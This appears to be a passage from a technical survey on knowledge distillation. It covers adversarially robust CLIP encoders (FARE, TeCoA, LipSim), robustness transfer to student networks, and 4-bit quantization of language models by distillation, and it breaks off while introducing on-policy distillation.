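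$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This loss has no preservation term. It falls as the encoder places an image closer to the right ImageNet phrase than to the others, and nothing else in the embedding affects it. For example, ImageNet has a class for sports cars but almost none for individual car models, so training can blur the differences between car models without raising the loss. On a test of naming car models, the original CLIP scored 77.9%. TeCoA scored 50.1% after training against changes of up to 2/255, and 37.9% with changes of up to 4/255.

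In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) compared the attacks that TeCoA and FARE use in training. Attacks on TeCoA's loss lowered the average cosine similarity between an image and its label from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered the similarity to a detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Attacks on FARE's loss, which doesn't use labels, lowered the label similarity to 0.170 and the caption similarity to 0.157. TeCoA therefore trains the encoder mostly to resist attacks that weaken the match between an image and its label.

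TeCoA's loss also doesn't depend on the length of an embedding, because it uses cosine similarity. Length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA uses CLIP's output without rescaling it, so arbitrary changes in length can make its answers worse.

### Matching the original encoder under attack

FARE replaces the labels with the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$, which acts as a frozen teacher:

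$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|^2$$

The condition under the maximum means that no colour value in $z$ differs from the corresponding value in $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The student receives the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's embedding of the clean one.

This term acts as both the property loss and the preservation loss. The clean image $x$ is one of the permitted values of $z$, so the loss is always at least $\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|^2$. Reducing it therefore also keeps the student's embeddings of clean images close to the teacher's, in both direction and length. There is no weight $\lambda$, but $\varepsilon$ controls a similar trade-off, with a larger value giving more robustness and poorer preservation. Training takes two passes through ImageNet, without labels, and about 0.2% of the computation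 used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small move in the embedding means a small change in its cosine similarity to any text $t$:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$$

The proof scales both image embeddings to length one. The similarity to a text can't change by more than the distance between these two scaled vectors. The change in the embedding and the difference in scaling each add to that distance by at most the size of the change divided by the embedding's length, which gives the factor of 2.

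If the original embedding has length 20 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, its similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1, even if the text describes things that never appeared in training. TeCoA does not guarantee such a limit.

In practice, the embeddings move further. For the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, the average squared distance from the original embeddings on clean ImageNet images was 32.7, so a typical distance is about 5.7. For an embedding of length 20, the theorem would allow the similarity to change by 0.57, twice the average similarity between an image and its own label. The theorem gives a reason to keep the distance small, but the evidence for FARE comes from tests.

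It also doesn't cover LLaVA, which doesn't compare image embeddings with text embeddings. LLaVA uses CLIP's second-to-last layer, which has a vector for each image patch, while FARE's loss constrains only the single vector summarising the whole image. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in the loss, but this used more memory and brought no improvement.

### How well LLaVA works with the new encoders

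Schlarmann and colleagues swapped each encoder into LLaVA and left the rest of the system unchanged. The scores below are averages over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The last column shows how far each encoder moved from the original on clean images.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Mean squared distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
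| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.6 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 236.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 292.7 |

The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 did better than both TeCoA encoders on clean and attacked images. It is only partly robust, since an attack of 4/255 cut its score by 60%. Making LLaVA output a chosen sentence was much harder than making it give a wrong answer. At 4/255, the chosen-sentence attack never worked on the encoders trained at 4/255, and it worked 2% of the time on the weaker FARE encoder.

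In zero-shot classification, the original encoder averaged 73.1% on clean images from 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The two FARE encoders averaged 67.0% and 61.1%, and the two TeCoA encoders 60.0% and 54.2%. FARE's advantage under attack was less consistent here. When the encoders trained at 2/255 were attacked at 4/255, TeCoA scored 27.0% and FARE 20.5%.

FARE also failed to preserve CLIP's accuracy on satellite images. The original encoder classified 62.6% of them correctly, while the two FARE encoders classified 25.4% and 18.3% correctly, slightly worse than TeCoA. Both methods used only ImageNet's everyday photographs for training. As in Li and Hoiem's experiments, the preservation loss did little to maintain accuracy on images unlike those used in training.

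### Other ways to measure the distance

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replace FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that all distances become nearly equal in a space with many dimensions, so distance is a poor guide to which images are related, and that squared distance favours matching pixels over matching meaning.

Neither argument is convincing. FARE compares embeddings, not pixels. And for vectors of length one, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so any crowding of distances would affect cosine similarity just as much.

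More importantly, Sim-CLIP has no frozen teacher. Its loss compares the student's embedding of an attacked image with its embedding of the clean image. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would achieve the lowest possible loss, so each half of the loss treats one of the two embeddings as fixed to help prevent this. But the loss would also stay the same if training rotated all the embeddings together, and LLaVA would then receive inputs it wasn't trained on. Only the starting point and the short, gentle training keep the student close to the original encoder.

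In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, LLaVA captioned clean photographs from COCO, a standard collection, slightly better with the robust encoders than with the original CLIP. Its captions scored 125.6 with Sim-CLIP, 123.5 with FARE and 121.9 with the original. Under an attack of size 4/255, they scored 93.5 with Sim-CLIP and 86.4 with FARE. However, Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 31.0 for FARE on the same collection at the same attack size, and 3.1 for the original CLIP, which scored 13.5 in Hossain and Imteaj's tests. Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably much weaker, so it's unclear how Sim-CLIP would do against the stronger one.

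Waseda and colleagues keep FARE's loss and add a second term that trains the student to match each attacked image to a caption of about 50 words, written in advance by another model. For a mid-sized CLIP encoder, average zero-shot accuracy over 16 datasets rose from FARE's 50.3% to 51.6% on clean images, and from 22.4% to 25.8% under attack. Using labels instead of captions gave 49.7% and 23.3%, so the extra detail in the captions helped.

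With the larger encoder that LLaVA uses, training with captions raised average clean accuracy from FARE's 54.5% to 57.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 25.5% to 24.7%. The fall comes from one of the 12 datasets, a set of medical images with two possible answers. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as might happen if it always gave the same answer. An attack can't change a constant answer, so accuracy under attack means little without clean accuracy beside it. The caption-trained encoder scored 60.7% on the clean medical images and 28.4% under attack. Without that dataset, its average under attack would be 24.3%, compared with 23.5% for FARE.

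### A student that can't amplify changes

FARE's robustness has been shown only against the attacks that researchers have tried. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee of robustness, using DreamSim as the teacher.

Ghazanfari and colleagues first showed how easily an attack misleads DreamSim. People had seen a reference image and two variants and chosen the variant closer to the reference. DreamSim made the same choice 96.16% of the time. They then altered only the reference image, measuring the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a change of size 2.0 spread evenly alters each value by only about 1.3 levels out of 255. Attacks of that size reduced DreamSim's agreement with people to 0.93%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacker controlled DreamSim's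 choice almost completely.

The LipSim student is a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that its output never changes by more than its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

A network has this property if every layer has it. Most of LipSim's layers have the form

$$h(x) = x - 2W D^{-1} \max(0,\, W^\top x + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $D$ is a diagonal matrix computed from $W$ to keep the layer within the limit. With a single input and a single unit, this reduces to $x - \frac{2}{w}\max(0, wx+b)$. When $wx+b$ is negative, the output is $x$, with a slope of 1. When it is positive, the output is $-x - 2b/w$, with a slope of −1. Two inputs can therefore never end up further apart than they started, whatever values training gives to $w$ and $b$.

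The last step projects the embedding to length one. This preserves the 1-Lipschitz property as long as the embedding was at least that long beforehand, which it was for every image in the test. The distance between two images is $d(x_1,x_2) = 1 - f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)$, and the guarantee takes one line:

$$|d(x_1+\delta, x_2) - d(x_1,x_2)| = |(f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1))\cdot f(x_2)| \le \|f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

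The first inequality holds because $f(x_2)$ has length one, and the second because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. An attack of size 0.1 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.1.

The same reasoning shows when a choice between variants $x_0$ and $x_1$ is safe. An attack on the reference image can shrink the gap between the two distances by at most $\|\delta\|\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|$. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, and the variants' embeddings are 0.8 apart, no $\delta$ with norm below $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ can reverse the choice.

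Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the student to match DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on human choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched people's at each attack size.

| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LipSim | 85.58 | 82.89 | 79.82 | 72.20 | 61.84 |

These results are for one strong attack, and the guarantee covers far fewer choices. For the same version of LipSim, the share of choices that were both correct and provably safe was 62.88% at size 0.14 and only 11.18% at size 0.42. Fine-tuning that demanded a wider gap between the two distances raised the share at size 0.42 to 23.46% but lowered the score without an attack to 82.89%.

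### What each design gives up

FARE gives up certainty. A better attack could lower every robust score in its table, and nothing in the encoder's design limits how far.

LipSim loses a good deal of the behaviour of its teacher, DreamSim. Given their scores without an attack, LipSim must choose differently from DreamSim in at least 10.6% of cases, and could do so in up to 18.3%. In another test, which identified images by finding the most similar labelled ones, accuracy fell from 99.0% with DreamSim to 85.3% with LipSim.

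Some of this loss is unavoidable because the teacher breaks the constraint. Attacks of size 1.0 on DreamSim moved images an average distance $d$ of about 0.6 from their originals. An attack of that size can move LipSim's embedding by at most 1.0. For vectors of length one, $d$ is half the squared distance between them, so it can't exceed 0.5 in LipSim. LipSim therefore can't match DreamSim on both the original and the attacked images, however it is trained. It shouldn't copy DreamSim's reaction to attacks, but a limit on sensitivity also applies to small differences that are meaningful.

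FARE is also easier for a developer to adopt than LipSim. LLaVA can use FARE's encoder directly. LipSim's final training stage uses human choices and has no preservation loss, so its embeddings can drift from DreamSim's. A search engine that stores DreamSim embeddings would probably have to recompute them all to switch to LipSim.

The robustness figures for FARE and LipSim aren't comparable. FARE's attacks limit the change to each pixel value. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a change with an L2 norm of about 6.1, about three times the 2.0 at which LipSim scored 72.20%.

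### Does robustness pass from teacher to student?

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) found in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that ordinary distillation from a robust teacher isn't enough to make a student robust. Their teacher was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on ImageNet. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.003, less than one level out of 255, the teacher classified 59.4% of images correctly. A ResNet-18 student distilled from it classified 1.5% correctly, slightly fewer than a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone. On clean images the student was right 66.3% of the time, more often than its teacher, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed that the student lacked robustness.

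Distillation matches outputs at the training images, while an attack exploits how the outputs change around them. Suppose the teacher and student both have a classification loss of 0.1 on some image, which means they give the right class a probability of 90%. If an attack of size 0.01 raises the teacher's loss at a rate of 5 per unit, the loss reaches 0.15 and the probability is still 86%. If the same attack raises the student's loss at a rate of 300 per unit, the loss reaches 3.1 and the probability falls to under 5%. The distillation loss on the clean image doesn't measure this difference.

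Shao and colleagues therefore add a term that compares the rates directly:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell_S(x) - \nabla_x \ell_T(x)\big\|$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ are the student's and teacher's classification losses and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. No attacked images are needed in training. With this term, the ResNet-18 student got 37.5% of the attacked images right, but its clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%.

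A student trained this way is provably at least as robust as its teacher if it matches the teacher perfectly on the data and both networks behave linearly throughout the region in which the teacher is robust. Real networks are roughly linear only over short distances, which may be why the student falls further behind as attacks grow. At an attack size of 0.01, the teacher still got 49.0% right and the student 9.2%.

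Shao and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained vision transformer with the gradient term and the same teacher, and it lost no accuracy on clean images (77.6% before, 77.7% after). Its accuracy under a strong combination of attacks at 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%. The teacher's clean accuracy was only 63.1%, so this student took on some of the teacher's robustness while disagreeing with many of its answers.

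On CIFAR-10, ordinary distillation passed on some robustness. Under an attack of 1/255, the distilled student got 42.7% right, compared with 7.4% for a student trained on labels and 82.4% for the teacher. At 8/255, the distilled student got 6.0% and the teacher 56.7%. Adding the gradient term raised the student's score at 8/255 to 17.8%. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains the student to give the teacher's answer for the clean image when shown the attacked one, much as FARE does with embeddings, raised it to 20.7%. Combining the two raised it to 27.5%, less than half the teacher's score.

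In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a smaller CLIP student with two teachers, the original CLIP for clean images and a robust version for attacked ones. The weight on each teacher depends on its confidence. Compared with the baseline, the student's accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 61.8% to 63.5%. Its accuracy under attack hardly changed, from 49.0% to 49.3% at 1/255 and from 13.8% to 12.9% at 4/255. The abstract reports a robustness gain of 4.32 points for this student, which doesn't match the detailed results. Accuracy under attack rose more for a ResNet-101 student, from 20.4% to 27.3% at 1/255.

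### Agreeing with the teacher under attack

A robust student is not necessarily a faithful one. Two networks can each withstand most attacks and still fail on different images. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, extend fidelity from individual inputs to everything near them. They call a student an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-faithful imitator around an image $x$ if

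$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f_T(x') - f_S(x')\|_\infty \le \delta$$

In words, no image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ makes the two models' probabilities for any class differ by more than $\delta$.

Their training method searches for the change $\delta_0$ that makes the student and teacher differ most, and then reduces the difference there:

$$L = \alpha T^2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_S(x+\delta_0),\, f_T(x+\delta_0)\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log f_S(x)_y\big)$$

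ARD compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one. Here both models receive the attacked image, so if the attack changes the teacher's answer, the student should change its answer too. RSLAD, another robust method in the comparison, works like ARD but replaces the true labels with the teacher's probabilities.

Lamb and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with students about half the size of the teacher. Agreement in the table is the share of images on which the two models agreed and no attack was found that made them disagree. The second-to-last column is the average of the largest difference in probability that an attack found, and the last column is the average of the proven upper bound on the difference.

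| Student | Agreement at 4/255 | Agreement at 8/255 | Difference found at 4/255 | Proven limit at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 60% | 42% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| ARD | 67% | 61% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| RSLAD | 76% | 62% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Faithful distillation | 80% | 71% | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Faithful distillation scored best on every measure here, and usually did on handwritten digits too. On small pictures of clothing, RSLAD students agreed with the teacher more often. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their agreement rate was 93.1%, compared with 90.3% for faithful distillation.

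The proven limits come from replacing each layer with simpler upper and lower bounds, which become looser as the permitted change grows. At 8/255, the limit for the faithful student was 0.86, although the attack found an average difference of only 0.25. At 12/255, the limit was 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

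## Does a language model behave the same after conversion to 4-bit numbers?

Developers usually release a language model with each parameter stored as a 16-bit number. Quantization stores these numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster to run. A 4-bit format is a hard constraint. It is also a clean test of how well a student keeps its teacher's behaviour, because the student starts with the teacher's architecture and parameters, and the developer wants none of its answers to change.

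### Rounding to NVFP4

NVFP4 is a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's recent chips can compute with directly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QATFactory*, set out how it works. Each code stands for one of 15 values:

$$0,\ \pm0.5,\ \pm1,\ \pm1.5,\ \pm2,\ \pm3,\ \pm4,\ \pm6$$

To recover a weight, the chip multiplies this value by two scales, one shared by sixteen neighbouring weights and one shared by the whole matrix. Including the scales, each weight takes about 4.5 bits.

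Suppose the largest weight in a group of 16 is 0.12. A combined scale of 0.02 turns the value 6 into 0.12 and the other positive values into 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. A weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04, and one of 0.095 becomes 0.08. While the model runs, the chip also rounds the activations to 4 bits, which adds more error.

The simplest conversion only rounds the weights. Very large models lose little accuracy this way. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, report that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on the AIME24 mathematics competition both in its official 8-bit version and after rounding to NVFP4. Smaller models often lose several points.

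### Equal loss, different predictions

A developer can recover some of this loss by rounding the weights during training. The training program keeps a precise copy of every weight and rounds it each time the model runs. It then applies the gradient to the precise copy, as if the rounding had not happened. In the example above, a few small updates might move the precise weight from 0.047 to 0.051, so that it rounds to 0.06 instead of 0.04.

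Quantization-aware training (QAT) does this with an ordinary task loss. For a language model, that is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) instead uses the KL divergence from the frozen 16-bit original, at temperature 1. This loss has no term for the actual next token, so it trains the model only to match the original.

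Xin and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two on Llama Nemotron Super V1, a 49-billion-parameter model. They trained each version on about 0.3 billion tokens from the model's own fine-tuning data and tested it on 5,000 held-out samples.

| Version | Cross-entropy on the text | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.408 | 0 |
| QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| QAD | 0.416 | 0.004 |

QAT fully restores the original model's task loss, while QAD leaves it slightly worse. But the QAT model's predictions are nearly 80 times further from the original's in KL divergence than the QAD model's are.

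The student and the original can have equal cross-entropy but different predictions, because cross-entropy is an average and uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. Suppose a text has two positions and the vocabulary has two tokens. The original gives the actual next token a probability of 50% at the first position and 80% at the second, while the student gives it 80% and then 50%. Both have an average cross-entropy of 0.46, but the KL divergence between them is 0.22 at the first position and 0.19 at the second. With a larger vocabulary, the student can also redistribute probability among the other tokens without changing its cross-entropy.

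QAT can therefore make up for rounding errors in some places by fitting the text better than the original model did in others. Xin and colleagues describe it as effectively an additional stage of training. Perplexity, a common score for compressed models, is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that random errors in the log-probabilities can cancel out and leave perplexity unchanged.

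The comparison gives no KL figure for plain rounding, so we can't tell how much closer QAD brought the student to the teacher. It also lacks a 16-bit model given the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of QAT's 0.311 comes from the retraining and how much from the 4-bit format.

### Skills learned by reinforcement learning

The choice of loss matters most for models whose last stage of training was reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model writes its own answers to problems, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The dataset contains only the problems, so developers who later retrain the model often use older material, such as the worked answers it imitated before reinforcement learning.

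AceReason Nemotron 1.1, with 7 billion parameters, learned mathematics and programming this way. The table gives its accuracy in percent on two years of the AIME competition and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The QAT model and the first QAD model were trained on the older worked answers.

| Version | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
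| Plain rounding | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| QAT | 62.1 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| QAD, maths and code | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| QAD, maths only | 71.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| QAD, code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| QAD, random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

On AIME25, rounding lowered the score by 4.8 points and QAT lowered it by another 12.6, so rounding without retraining was better than QAT. QAD recovered 3.3 of the 4.8 points. QAT trains the student to imitate the older answers, which undoes part of what it learned from reinforcement learning. QAD uses the same answers only as text on which to compare the student with the teacher.

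The age of the data doesn't fully explain QAT's lower scores. Xin and colleagues added answers generated from the reinforcement-learning problems to the training data for another model, Nemotron 3 Nano. QAT still lowered its score on a graduate-level science test from 73.0% to 66.0%, while plain rounding gave 71.6% and QAD gave 72.7%.

QAT does less harm to models with simpler training histories. Llama Nemotron Super V1, which learned mostly from worked examples, scored 46.0% on AIME25 before rounding and 32.3% after it. QAT raised the score to 41.5%, and QAD raised it to 45.6%. The two methods did about equally well on a model that answers questions about images and had only one stage of fine-tuning, but rounding had done that model very little harm.

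Xin and colleagues took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss from each run and kept the one with the best benchmark average. This selection favours trained models over plain rounding, so gains of a point or less may not be real. The selection can't explain a 16-point gap between QAT and QAD.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, found a similar pattern with 3-bit weights. Rounding alone cut the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, from 82.9% to 0.8% on three mathematics tests. After task retraining, the model scored 21.4 points below the original, and after distillation it scored 9.3 points below. For a smaller model that had learned from worked answers, the gaps were 10.5 and 8.1 points. However, DeepSeek R1 had written both the retraining data and the answers that the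 smaller model first learned from, so task retraining may have suited that model because the text was familiar rather than because of its original training method.

A developer who still has the reinforcement-learning set-up can include the rounding in training. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and it averaged 50.8% on five mathematics tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average was 52.1% before rounding and 48.1% after. The loss doesn't refer to a teacher, so this method trains a good 4-bit model rather than copying an existing one.

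### How far the repair reaches

In the lower rows of the AceReason table, distillation on code alone restored the mathematics scores almost as well as distillation on both subjects. Xin and colleagues conclude that the teacher's output probabilities carry implicit knowledge of all its subjects, even when the text covers only one.

A simpler explanation is that the student is a rounded copy of the teacher, so it never lost most of its mathematical ability. Code and mathematics probably use many of the same weights, and correcting the rounding errors in those weights helps both. The results for random tokens fit this explanation. The teacher's predictions on random tokens can contain little useful knowledge of mathematics, but the student trained on them was no worse overall than a model that was only rounded.

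Xu and colleagues also found that students trained on code matched or beat those trained on mathematics in three of four comparisons on AIME25, a mathematics test. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and other changes of subject went badly. Lv and colleagues used mathematical text to set the scales when rounding a model to 3 bits, then distilled it on Wikipedia articles. Its mathematics score fell sharply and never fully recovered. Even data from the right source can lower a score. When Nemotron 3 Nano trained only on answers generated from the reinforcement-learning problems, it scored 82.7% on AIME25, below the 85.0% from plain rounding, though its other four scores rose.

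Xu and colleagues, most of them at the company Together AI, provide the best independent check on NVIDIA's method, because they measured the KL divergence on text unrelated to the training data. For Qwen3.5-9B, rounding lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 71.7% to 65.4%, and QAD raised it to 68.9%, recovering more than half of the loss. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 82.3% to 63.7% after rounding and recovered completely, to 83.0%, after QAD. But QAD reduced the average KL divergence on chats, web text and Wikipedia by only an eighth, from 0.078 to 0.068.

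In the same study, the 230-billion-parameter model MiniMax M2.7 scored 66.9% on average before conversion, 66.6% after rounding and 69.1% after QAD. The QAD student therefore can't have kept all of its teacher's answers. Developers have nevertheless begun to use QAD for new models. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), for example, describes using it on a 4-billion-parameter model that had lost accuracy in NVFP4.

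### Matching the layers as well

Tu and colleagues added the CKA term because they suspected that matching outputs alone was changing the student's internal activations. They checked this layer by layer using CKA, which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. In Nemotron 3 Nano, QAD lowered the score between the original and the student to 0.740 at the last layer, although the two models gave similar outputs.

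Their remedy compares the output of every block of layers in the student with the corresponding block in the teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{KL}} + w\,L_{\text{CKA}}, \qquad w = \frac{L_{\text{KL}}}{L_{\text{CKA}}}$$

The training program recalculates $w$ at each step and treats it as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. This keeps the two terms' contributions to the loss equal, so nobody has to choose a weight by hand. On the smaller of the paper's two models, the extra term increased the time per step by 0.5% and peak memory by 7%.

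| Version | Nemotron: AIME25 | Nemotron: LiveCodeBench | Nemotron: last-layer CKA | Qwen3-4B: AIME25 | Qwen3-4B: last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 72.1 | 1 | 79.6 | 1 |
| Plain rounding | 85.0 | 68.9 | 0.983 | 62.9 | 0.99 |
| QAD | 87.9 | 68.9 | 0.740 | 68.5 | 0.86 |
| QAD with CKA term | 88.3 | 70.3 | 0.985 | 72.3 | 0.97 |

The CKA term restored the last-layer score and raised accuracy modestly, by 0.4 and 1.4 points on Nemotron. The Nemotron gains are uncertain because Tu and colleagues probably didn't rerun the original, the rounded model and plain QAD under their own conditions. The scores for all three are identical to those Xin and colleagues had already published.

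Tu and colleagues infer that the drift inside the student harms its reasoning, and that preserving the teacher's internal geometry is important for keeping its abilities. The results for plain rounding count against a simple version of this. Rounding left CKA close to perfect, at 0.983 on Nemotron and 0.99 on Qwen3-4B, the highest of the Qwen students, yet it gave the lowest AIME25 score on both models. QAD had by far the lowest CKA and beat rounding by 2.9 and 5.6 points.

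A 4-bit model can have a high CKA score and still choose different tokens from the original. Rounding shifts every weight slightly, which preserves the broad pattern of activations that dominates CKA, but small errors can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A low score doesn't necessarily mean damage, either. Language models normally rescale each token's final activations to a standard length before they compute the logits, so if a student's activations grow longer for some tokens than for others, CKA can fall while every output stays the same.

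The experiment supports the narrower claim that a CKA term may help a student learn when it is already matching the teacher's outputs. CKA is a poor measure of how much of the teacher's behaviour the student has kept.

### Answers that change while the score holds

Like cross-entropy, a benchmark average can stay nearly the same while a model's behaviour changes. Dutta and colleagues compared compressed language models with their originals question by question and found that accuracy typically moved by less than 2 points while 5% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong.

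Conversion errors often turn wrong answers into right ones. The proposed explanation is that a model's wrong answers have a smaller lead in probability over the runner-up, so errors change them more easily. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave its first choice an average lead of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit conversion changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Many of the changed wrong answers became correct, which offset much of the loss in accuracy.

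In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 questions. They converted it to two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and Q4_K_M, without distillation.

| Format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 points |
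| NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 points |

Some answers change even without a conversion, because servers don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. On a smaller set of 2,400 questions, restarting the server with the same NVFP4 model changed at most 22 answers, while the conversion to NVFP4 changed 136, so the format caused most of the changes.

The changes fall mainly where the original was undecided. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that another system can pick the best one. If the original scores two answers $m$ apart, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error that quantization adds to this gap, the chance that the preference reverses is roughly

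$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% for a tie, 16% for a gap of one $\sigma$ and 2% for a gap of two. This formula overestimated the total number of reversals in all 30 combinations of model and format, but at least 89% of reversals did occur within two $\sigma$. Larger models had fewer close calls, and so fewer reversals.

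In one of these models, 119 of 2,985 preferences reversed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. Shewale and colleagues stress that such changes are not necessarily harmful. When their reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, quantization changed the chosen solution for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and format, but changed the final answer for only 3% to 10%.

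Xin and colleagues don't report how many answers QAD changes, but their KL figures allow a rough estimate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 altered copies of 19 models and found that, for a given model and text, the share of positions where the most likely token changes grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. When the logits shift slightly, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. The rate of changed choices therefore falls proportionally less than the KL divergence. In 4-bit versions of Google's Gemma 3 made with quantization-aware training, the KL divergence was 29% to 57% of its value after plain rounding, and the rate of changed choices was 55% to 77% of its value after plain rounding.

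The multiplier in front of the square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. At those values, QAD would change 1% to 4% of Llama Nemotron Super V1's tokens, and QAT would change 7% to 32%. The true figures could differ, because Felicio did not test distilled models and QAT's divergence is slightly above the range where the rule fits best. Felicio recommends comparing reports by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. The share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, and this ratio varied much less between texts than the multiplier did.

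All of these rates apply when both models have read the same preceding text, but a model that reasons at length generates its own. In a 5,000-token answer, a rate of 1% means about 50 places where the student's top token differs from the teacher's, and the two answers can diverge after the first.

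## Does it help to train a language model student on its own outputs?

Quantization-aware distillation compares the student with the teacher on text from a fixed dataset, but in use the student continues its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a context that the training texts may never have contained, which makes further mistakes more likely. A student with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake at each token has a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-token answer without one.

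### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that the student has written. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions.) Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out a general version of the method:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
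2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer and computes its probabilities for the next token at every position. This takes a single pass, because the teacher doesn't write anything.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at each position and adjusts the student to bring them closer.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The student has to write passable answers before training on its own outputs can work, so developers usually fine-tune it on existing answers first. The gradient calculation treats each answer as fixed text, so it doesn't account for how changing the student changes which answers it will write.

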